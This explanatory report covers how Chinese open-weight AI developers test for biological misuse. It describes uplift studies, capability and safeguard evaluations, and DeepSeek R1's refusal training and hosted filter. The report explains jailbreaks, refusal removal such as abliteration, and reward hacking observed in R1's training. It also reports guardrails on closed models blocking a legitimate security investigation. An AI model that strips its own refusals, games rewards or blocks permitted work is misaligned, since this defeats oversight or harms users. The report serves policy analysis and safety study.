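# Biosecurity testing and safeguards of Chinese open-weight AI developers

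## Background: open weights, biological misuse and how models are tested for it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold most of what the model has learned. American companies generally withhold the weights of their most capable models and offer those models only as hosted services, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Several Chinese companies have become well known by publishing theirs.

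Biological misuse is the use of a model to help make, obtain or spread a harmful pathogen or toxin. Safety documents usually group it with chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse as CBRN. A language model only produces text, so a person would still have to do the laboratory work. But a model can advise on planning an experiment and working out why it failed, which are a large part of what trained biologists do better than novices.

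Researchers call the gain from such advice uplift, meaning how much better a person can do a task with a model than without one. In practice they compare two groups, because nobody can attempt the same task afresh twice. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, covers models released up to October 2025. It found that non-experts who wrote a virology protocol with the help of leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A successful experiment takes more than a feasible protocol, but the institute also found in internal studies that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

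### The developers and their newest models

Among China's open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are young companies whose main business is AI models. Alibaba and Tencent are internet giants, and Xiaomi is best known for its phones. Many Chinese labs first built on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Much of the world noticed their progress only when DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

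| Developer (model family) | Newest model found, as of early December 2026 | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 (17 October) | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen4-Max (16 November), the flagship; Qwen4-35B-A3B (4 December), a small model | No for Qwen4-Max; yes for the small model |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October) | Yes, since early November |
| Z.ai (GLM) | GLM-5.4 (23 November) | Not at launch; promised for later |
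| Tencent (Hy) | Hy4 (4 November) | Yes, since 20 November |
| MiniMax | An update in October | Unconfirmed |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | MiMo-V2.6 series (September) | Yes |

DeepSeek described its October model as a minor update (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*). *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists it among that month's open releases. MiniMax claimed that its update cut costs by 70% (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*). The Xiaomi entry comes from SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

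The same company may publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but not those of Qwen4-Max (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Less than three weeks later, it released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone download the model and use it commercially, according to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*. Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3 but says it won't release those of GLM-5.4 until it has finished hardening the model for safety. It has set no date, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

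Developers now tend to offer even their open flagship models as hosted services before releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. The weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Tencent released Hy4's weights 16 days after launching the hosted model, judging by the date of TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). This interval matters for safety because it is the last time a developer can both watch how people use the model and change every copy of it.

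Comparisons between Chinese open-weight models and American models often focus on capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it on a stated measure. The lag depends on the measure, so a short lag in coding does not necessarily mean a short lag in biology.

### What publishing weights means

One commercial reason to publish a model's weights is a shortage of computing capacity. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let a company in this position use the hardware of everyone else who hosts the model. He thinks American export controls on advanced chips make this more attractive to Chinese labs but do not fully explain the strategy.

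An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how its developer made it, but an open-weight release may disclose nothing about the training data. Outsiders therefore usually cannot look up whether an open-weight model was trained on hazardous biological information, so they have to test the model or trust what the developer says.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall or patch the copies that people have downloaded. A company can fix a weakness in a hosted model for all users at once, but when it releases a corrected version of an open-weight model, anyone can keep using the old one.

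The developer also cannot monitor private use. According to Xataka, the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers program with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, where prompts need not reach Z.ai. That privacy appeals to Revolut, but it would also hide the activity of someone with worse intentions. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic, by contrast, was able to ban and report accounts that had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees.

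A licence can restore a little formal control over open weights. Z.ai dropped the very permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.3 and now requires a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion. This term may influence a large cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to affect an anonymous individual.

Hardware is a more practical limit, but it restricts some models more than others. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is far too large to run on an ordinary computer, but a compressed version of Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a single graphics card. People without the hardware for a large model can rent access from a third-party host, and that host, not the developer, then decides what monitoring to apply.

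### Two kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. A harmless example in biology is a question about a failed classroom experiment. A student has followed a standard protocol for copying a piece of DNA, but nothing shows up in the result, and the model has to suggest what went wrong and what to check first. A good answer shows practical laboratory judgement that textbooks often leave out.

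The UK AI Security Institute uses open-ended questions of this type and compares the answers with those of human experts, who scored 44% on its biology troubleshooting set. Some questions include photographs, such as of colonies in a petri dish, because a novice may not know how to describe the problem in words. In longer tasks, the model writes a whole protocol, which other models grade on a ten-point scale. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute tested a selection of the protocols in a real laboratory to check that the scale was meaningful, a check that a multiple-choice test can't provide.

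A safeguard evaluation tests how often a model or service declines harmful requests, and how well those refusals hold up under pressure. The simplest version uses requests with a stated harmful purpose, such as a message from someone who asks for help with a microbe and says he wants to make his neighbours ill. The model should decline, and the tester can mark the answer without knowing biology. A careful evaluation also includes innocent requests, because otherwise a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Overcautious safeguards can block legitimate work. When investigators at Hugging Face studied a break-in at the company, the guardrails of advanced closed models blocked part of their work as a suspected attack.

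Testers usually try to get past a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts that get the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. They can count how many attempts succeed, or measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. The UK institute needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system and more than 7 hours for another that came out six months later. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden this difference, since both systems were eventually jailbroken.

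A low score on one kind of test does not show how a model would score on the other. A weak model may agree to every harmful request but give useless answers, so it would do badly on both tests and might still be of little help to an attacker. A strong model may know a great deal of biology but decline nearly all such requests, and it would look safe in a safeguard evaluation only for as long as its refusals held. The UK institute says of its own jailbreak results that compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since it does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

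Some statistical evidence also suggests that models' capability and their resistance to attack are only weakly related. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The attacks covered many kinds of harmful request, so the figure is not specific to biology, but it fits the institute's broader conclusion that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

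The two tests can also interfere with each other. If a model refuses some questions in a capability evaluation, its score falls even though its knowledge is intact. Testers who want to know the most a model could do for a determined user therefore need to count refusals separately or test a version of the model that does not refuse.

### Three layers of protection, and which of them travel

Developers can act at three points: before the main training run, after it, and at the moment of use.

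Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Recent Chinese examples come mainly from cybersecurity. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Tencent said it had removed material on subjects such as exploit development and penetration testing from Hy4's training data, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Neither example is much evidence about filtering in biology, where the same papers may be useful for both vaccine research and misuse. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that filtering can keep out harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but considers it unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in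 practice.

Refusal training comes after the main training run and teaches a model to decline certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, but the model becomes less likely to share it. Alibaba seems to have used different safeguards for different hazards in Qwen4-Max. According to Stan, it removed data aimed at boosting cyberattack skills and added safety training for CBRN risks.

System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a host runs around a model while it is in use. A separate program might scan each answer before the user sees it, or flag an account repeatedly used to ask about a dangerous subject. Hosts can update these controls within hours and combine several of them, so a filter may still catch a jailbreak that works on the model.

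Someone who downloads a model's weights gets none of the developer's system-level safeguards, such as filters, and a third-party host has to build its own. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can cheaply alter published weights so that the model stops refusing. This is called refusal removal, and one common form of it is abliteration. Data filtering holds up best after release, because a user cannot switch on knowledge that the model never acquired. A user could still try to add that knowledge by training the model further on the missing material or pasting documents into a prompt, but would first have to find the material and recognise it as useful. A model whose weights are withheld can therefore rely on all three layers, while an open-weight model in the hands of a determined user may have only data filtering.

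### What a safety disclosure normally contains

Developers usually report on safety in a model card, a short document that accompanies a release, or in a system card, which tends to be longer and also covers the safeguards of the product built around the model. The format is no longer only Western, and Tencent (2026) promised to release system cards with the weights of Hy4. But a card doesn't necessarily contain much about safety, and some consist mostly of coding scores.

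A full disclosure identifies the exact model version tested and says what the company did to the training data. It gives the results of capability evaluations in dangerous fields, ideally next to a human baseline, because readers cannot interpret a score of 60% without knowing whether experts get 40% or 90%. It should also say how hard the testers tried, including whether the model had search tools, how many attempts it got, and whether refusals lowered its score. It should report safeguard results separately and describe the attacks used and the filters running at the time.

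Many disclosures also refer to thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which the company commits to strengthening safeguards or holding a model back. In biology, it might be the point at which a model gives novices substantial help towards making a weapon. Thresholds are useful mainly because they tie test results to decisions. If a company hasn't set one, it can publish a worrying score and still release the model without breaking a promise.

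The last common element is outside testing, by a government institute or a specialist firm. A tester who had two days with the public chat service learns less than one who had weeks with a version stripped of its safeguards. A company may also quote only the findings that suit it. A good disclosure therefore includes who the testers were, what access they had and whether they were free to publish.

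Refusal rates measured on a company's hosted service, with filters running, do not describe the open-weight model that people download. A developer needs to test that model without the filters, and again after trying to remove its refusals or train it further on biology. It needs to do this before release, while it can still decide to withhold the weights.

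## The main views on how dangerous Chinese releases are

How dangerous a Chinese release looks depends partly on the comparison. Releasing a model's weights looks reckless compared with running a closely monitored American service, but it may seem to add little risk if similar models are already online. The disagreement became a political fight in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. American officials then suggested several ways to restrict Chinese models, including a ban on their use in government systems and an emergency declaration that would limit commercial transactions.

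Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, shared it that day (Lichtenberg, 2026). The number had risen to 77 by the time the AI company Anthropic published a reply three days later (PPC Land), and to 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, even though they offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

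Biology was a small part of this debate. Most of the people quoted below were thinking about hacking, trade or military power, and their reasoning does not always apply to pathogens.

### Comparable models are already public

An American company might withhold its weights to keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists. If the terrorists can download a Chinese model that is about as good, withholding the weights hurts researchers and businesses but protects almost nobody.

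Ion Stoica, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. He also questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful systems. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue in Lawfare, a national security site, that U.S. export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though they think the United States could regulate AI better at home.

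The July letter offers less support for this view than its timing suggests. It does not mention China or biology, and the signatories never claim that withholding weights is futile. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that openness also has safety benefits. In their view, closed models can also fail or be breached, and outsiders may be unable to detect the problem. If a few closed models dominate, each becomes a single point of failure, whereas many researchers can look for weaknesses in an open model. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. That warning comes closest to Stoica's point, because it implies that other countries would keep developing AI whatever Washington did.

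The break-in at Hugging Face is a good example for supporters of open weights. When closed models hindered the investigation, the company ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But this example comes from computer security, where a defender can use a model's advice the same day. It doesn't show that public access to a biologically capable model would help defenders as quickly.

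The argument also depends on what "comparable" means. If Chinese models match American ones in coding but not in biology, releasing the withheld American weights would still add to what people can do in biology. The argument is also more troubling when companies use it repeatedly. Each can cite the last release as a reason why its own slightly better model makes no difference, yet some company has to publish first at each new level, and the abilities available to everyone keep rising even though no single release seems to matter. The argument isn't reassuring about the Chinese releases either, because if Stoica is right, they already determine how much help a malicious person can get.

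### Chinese models still trail the frontier

On 27 July, Anthropic published its chief executive Dario Amodei's reply to the letter. Some people had accused the company of wanting to outlaw its open competitors, so he began by denying this: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to reduce misuse, because legitimate businesses are not the likely attackers.

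His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Misuse is a secondary concern, but he thinks open-weight models from any country potentially carry a higher risk of it than closed models, because open weights are hard to monitor and impossible to recall.

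Amodei believes China cannot overtake the American frontier without American chips. He thinks distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring Chinese models "to within a few months of the US frontier", but not level with it.

People with different interests also describe a gap. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese developers were "not on the cutting edge because of the export controls". *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the American think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), who said early in the year that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Moonshot said that Kimi K3 trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News, although it claimed to beat some of them in particular tasks. Chinese companies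 have commercial reasons to play the gap down, so their admissions carry some weight, though Tang made his remark months before Kimi K3 came out. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts the Silicon Valley consensus on the gap at roughly six months but warns that capabilities are hard to measure.

If the gap is real, publishing the weights of the best American models would give everyone abilities that no open model yet has. Amodei does not make this comparison explicitly in his post, but it follows from his premises. The added danger depends on what those abilities are. If existing Chinese models already give a novice most of the help that any model can, a slightly better model may make little difference. But if only the newest American models can guide someone past the hardest steps, even a few months' delay could be valuable.

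Amodei's answer to the letter is most specific about biology. The signatories think broad access helps defenders, but he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He compares that task to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. This seems a better guide to biology than the Hugging Face case, since vaccines must be physically made and delivered. But he presents the imbalance between attack and defence as a worry, not a finding, and wants testing to settle the question.

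Amodei therefore supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would only work if they were global, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks it might, because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too. He also says developers may find ways to make open weights safer, and points to joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

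Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes Anthropic's proposals against distillation as an "indirect way of eliminating its major existing open source competitors". Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal. Readers may reasonably discount his policy preferences because of Anthropic's commercial interest, but other people can check the size of the gap.

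### Weak safeguards make Chinese releases more dangerous

A slightly weaker model that answers everything may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI told journalists that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." According to The Next Web, SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2 and judged it only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of them.

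Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the benefits for defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which would apply to American companies as much as to Chinese ones.

The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web also reported that the nonprofit Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can repair those models, but an attacker may get what he wants before they do. SaferAI's result is also difficult to interpret because its biology tasks were dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate research and misuse. Refusing such questions may frustrate honest scientists, and a model that never refuses them might still refuse to help somebody who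 openly said he wanted to cause an epidemic.

In *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, before Kimi K3, Remler argues that the United States should measure the danger of Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they lag. "Policy built on relative rankings breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows," he writes, and defeatism when the lead shrinks. This is a good reply to anyone who takes comfort from the capability lag alone, because if a Chinese model can help someone carry out a serious attack, the existence of a better American model doesn't make the attack less serious.

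Many of the dangers Remler describes come from the Chinese state, such as military use, surveillance and propaganda. The biological danger from open weights comes instead from what he calls "proxy empowerment", in which a Chinese company publishes a capable model with weak guardrails and hostile states or groups elsewhere use it without Beijing's help. China's government has plenty of trained scientists and may not need a chatbot's advice. But Remler worries that such advice could over time make riskier experiments possible in China, and he cites American government concerns about the country's biosafety record and its compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

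His main criticism is that several Chinese developers have signed international commitments on biological weapons but "implemented few if any safeguards". He found no Chinese technical papers that mentioned testing for biological risks. He notes that users can also remove the safeguards of American open-weight models through further training, but considers the problem worse for Chinese models because their default guardrails are weaker. He partly blames Western researchers and regulators who concentrate on American companies and give Chinese ones "a free pass". He says the most rigorous studies of how AI might assist with biological weapons have left out Chinese models.

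Remler doesn't recommend a ban. He proposes six measures, most of which would help the government find out what it is dealing with:

- The Department of Commerce would publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June it had published only three, weeks or months late.
- The Department of Commerce would also report twice a year on China's AI industry.
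- The same department would set security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.
- The Department of Energy would run a classified programme of adversarial testing.
- The government's cybersecurity agency would issue alerts about Chinese systems and set up a centre for sharing information about AI security.
- The State Department would meet a core group of allies every month to share information and coordinate their actions.

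His evidence on biology supports these proposals better than it supports some of his language. He writes that Chinese developers have "done nothing to address" biological risks, but he also reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refused most harmful biological queries by late 2025. He suspects that developers added refusals only after public benchmarks embarrassed them. He may well be right, but the refusals are safeguards whatever the motive. He also concedes that it "remains unclear" how far these models' abilities translate into a risk of misuse.

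Newer models still face the charge. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a commentary that CNAS republished in August, lists "a lack of guardrails" among the features of Kimi K3. It also argues that "a rush to ban the models is bound to fail", because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Stoica would probably agree with that last point, but he takes the spread of open models as a reason not to restrict American developers, while the commentary's title calls for tests, standards and some restrictions on Chinese models.

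### The alarm is overdrawn or one-sided

Some critics object more to singling out Chinese models than to the alarm itself. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a commentary in Just Security, argues that American policymakers are tempted to treat Chinese open-weight models as too risky and American ones as acceptable, which would make safety a "smokescreen for protectionism". It proposes instead that all models pass the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before they enter the American market. It also acknowledges that Chinese safety work lags behind American work. Amodei also wants one set of tests for all capable models, so the two sides agree more on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

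Others think outsiders underestimate what is happening in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, monitors the risks of frontier models and reports on Chinese policy. In May 2026 it said that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In September its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a warning from China's AI regulator about the combination of AI and biology, as well as Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, says Beijing "has not ignored" the risks of open weights and may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models.

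In August, however, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is compatible with the better news in May, because a model can refuse more often and still become more dangerous if its abilities grow faster. Many of the visible Chinese precautions concern hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of cybersecurity risk, but this is little evidence of how the company would handle a biological risk.

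Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, gives a more cautious version of the argument. He thinks Beijing wants openness in AI as well as security and control, and has not decided how to balance them. China's leader Xi Jinping called for openness in July, but he also called for security and control, so Webster disagrees with observers who concluded that China would publish weights whatever the risk. Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they evidently did not find the risk unacceptable.

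Webster expects that proof that a model had helped create a dangerous pathogen could change officials' minds. Even then, they might keep allowing open releases but require companies to filter training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Officials may also feel confident because China is a few months behind the United States, so they can expect American companies to run into new dangers first. These points explain why Beijing permits the releases without showing that it should, and Webster deliberately leaves aside whether such mitigations would be enough. The Next Web also cites his observation that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

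A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech could not tell whether talk of new Chinese limits on open models was driven by safety concerns or by fear of losing technology to foreigners. A rule meant to protect technology might keep the best weights in China without requiring anyone to test them for biological misuse.

Another reason to be less worried is doubt about how much AI models would help someone carry out a biological attack. Webster observes, in a passage about hacking, that the threat comes from "the user and their resources" as well as the model. This should apply at least as strongly to biology, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and some hands-on skill. Remler is far more alarmed about China, but he too calls the route from capability to misuse unclear. If most would-be attackers fail in the laboratory because of problems a chatbot can't fix, even a very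 knowledgeable model that never refuses may add little danger.

But uplift may exist even if nobody has demonstrated it in a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on novices are evidence against the most dismissive view, although its studies did not involve anyone making a weapon, and results for leading models may not apply to Chinese open-weight ones. The signatories' preference for acting on demonstrated harms is harder to defend in biology than in most fields, because the harm that has to be demonstrated could be an outbreak.

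### The questions on which the views part

Much of this disagreement concerns facts that somebody could check:

- Do Chinese developers test their models for biological misuse before release? Remler infers from their silence that they do not. A company might test without publishing the results, but outsiders would then have no way to tell whether it had looked carefully or ignored what it found.
- Do the models refuse harmful biological requests, and do the refusals survive jailbreaks? Papadatos's case depends heavily on this. Answers may also differ between companies and between versions of the same model, which would make it misleading to speak of "Chinese models" as a group.
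- Does anything bind the developers? A company can sign a voluntary commitment and ignore it. Webster's account gives more reason for reassurance if Chinese authorities would in fact stop a release on biological grounds.
- How capable are the models in biology? Stoica's argument needs them to be roughly as good as the models that American companies withhold, and the case for continued withholding needs them to be meaningfully worse.
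- What differs once someone removes the refusals? Users could try the same on American weights if a company published them. The fair comparison with a Chinese release is then between two models that both answer, and the difference lies in what each of them knows.

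## What DeepSeek and Alibaba have disclosed about testing and refusal training

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 and has described its safety work on the model in two documents. The main paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how the company trained R1 to avoid harmful answers. A longer safety report is in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The report covers many kinds of harm, from discrimination to cybercrime, but describes no test of whether R1 could help someone make a biological weapon.

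### How DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harmful answers

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. A computer can't check whether an answer is safe as it can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so DeepSeek trained a separate model, called a safety reward model, to do the scoring.

To train R1's safety reward model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Each answer was labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under guidelines DeepSeek had set in advance, and the reward model learned to tell the two apart. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge which answer in a pair was better. Each general question in R1's training belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, so R1 received no reward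 for helpfulness when it answered a safety question.

R1 wrote several answers to each question, and the training method compared each answer's reward with those of the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of four answers are safe and score 1, while the other two are unsafe and score 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the safe answers get an advantage of +1 and the unsafe ones get −1. Training then makes answers like the safe ones more likely. If all four answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

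The safety reward model scored R1's written reasoning as well as its final answer. This was sensible because R1 reasons at length before it answers, and anyone who runs the weights can read that reasoning, which could contain dangerous information even when the final answer is a refusal.

DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's reinforcement learning. It found that longer training on such rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without giving better answers. The number of steps doesn't measure how strong R1's refusals are.

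DeepSeek's description of the reward model does not break down the 106,000 prompts by subject, though some may well concern pathogens or toxins. It also does not specify whether anyone with biological expertise helped label the answers, and it may take a biologist to notice a dangerous step in a laboratory protocol.

### The filter on DeepSeek's hosted service

DeepSeek also runs what it calls a risk control system around R1 on its own service. This is a system-level safeguard, so it does not come with the weights. The Nature supplement explains how it works:

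1. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords associated with safety and ethical problems.
2. If the question contains a listed term, the software sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, along with written instructions for reviewing it.
3. V3 checks R1's answer against eleven safety standards and reports the number of any standard that the answer breaks.
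4. The system uses this review to decide whether to retract the conversation.

The safety report refers to biology most clearly in its sixth standard, which forbids advice on making dangerous items, including "weapons, ammunition, drugs, controlled biochemicals". "Controlled biochemicals" could cover a regulated toxin but is an odd description of a virus. The same standard also forbids methods for violent crime or terrorism, so V3 should flag an answer that openly helps with a biological attack. The standard has no specific guidance on laboratory questions that could serve either legitimate research or misuse.

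V3 reviews only the conversations that the keyword search flags, so the filter's coverage of biology depends heavily on the keyword list. DeepSeek says the list is comprehensive but does not include it in the safety report.

DeepSeek recommends that other companies offering R1 as a service build a similar system, and says they can adapt the standards to their own needs. It also publishes the full review instructions, so a responsible host could reuse much of DeepSeek's work. But using the weights doesn't require such a system, and someone who downloads R1 to misuse it has no reason to build one.

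### What DeepSeek tested, with and without the filter

DeepSeek reports R1's results on six public safety benchmarks. They cover subjects such as discrimination, violence, fraud, self-harm and privacy, and one also tests whether a model refuses harmless questions. DeepSeek does not report a separate biology score for any of them, though some of the questions may concern biological weapons.

The company also wrote its own test, with four broad categories: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical problems. These divide into 28 subcategories, each with 20 questions in Chinese and the same 20 in English, for a total of 1,120. No subcategory is named for biology. A question about a pathogen might fit under "Violence" or "Threats to National Security", but with so few questions in each, any on biology could have had little effect on the results.

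OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection. DeepSeek says that GPT-4o's marks agreed with human judgements more than 95% of the time in a sample. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined its questions with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks.

| Measure | R1 without the filter | R1 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, all in-house questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
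| Unsafe answers, illegal behaviour | 28.9% | 6.6% |
| Unsafe answers, harmful behaviour | 32.5% | 13.0% |
| Rejections, all in-house questions | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Unsafe answers under jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Rejections under jailbreaks | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| Average safety score, six public benchmarks | 85.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour, but this is true only of the hosted service, which uses a filter. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of those questions, and this is the relevant result for someone who runs the weights privately.

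The jailbreak results are much worse. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share a base model, so the difference probably comes from their later training. The lack of a filter, which DeepSeek partly blames for the weakness of open models, can't explain the difference because neither model had one.

In DeepSeek's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 26.2% of the jailbreak prompts and OpenAI's o1 to 12.1%. DeepSeek says its figures for other companies' models reflect any external controls those companies run. They are therefore a fairer comparison for DeepSeek's hosted service than for R1's weights.

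R1 did particularly badly on the public benchmark HarmBench. It scored 35.0% without the filter, or 58.0% when DeepSeek hid its reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning often contained material that the final answer left out. DeepSeek attributes the poor result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. That may be right, but DeepSeek does not publish a breakdown of the score, so readers cannot check how R1 did on the more dangerous questions.

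R1 did better when DeepSeek asked its questions without jailbreaks. Across 50 languages, it scored 74.2% without the filter, about the same as GPT-4o, and 85.9% with it. DeepSeek concludes that the open version has a "moderate level" of safety. This seems a fair description of R1's responses to ordinary users, but not of its responses to jailbreaks.

All of these are safeguard evaluations. The safety report contains no capability evaluation for biological misuse and no threshold at which DeepSeek would withhold a model. DeepSeek did report that R1 correctly answered about 91% of the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. It presents this score as evidence of the model's quality and does not discuss what it might mean for misuse.

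DeepSeek took some of the report's benchmark scores from HELM, an independent testing platform, in April 2025, about three months after publishing R1's weights. Those scores could not have informed the decision to release R1, though DeepSeek may have run other tests beforehand.

DeepSeek acknowledges in an ethics statement in *DeepSeek-R1* that further training can undo a public model's protections. The safety report does not include a test of R1 after its refusals were removed, so readers don't learn how much work it takes to undo the protections.

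### What DeepSeek says about V4

The technical report on DeepSeek's next major generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains much less about safety. It covers preview versions of two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and its table of contents lists no safety section. In the chapters on post-training and performance, DeepSeek does not mention refusal training or report any safety tests. Its plans for future work include better efficiency and support for images and other media, but not safety.

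DeepSeek trained V4 by first making specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. DeepSeek does not mention a safety specialist, but it gives only examples of the areas covered.

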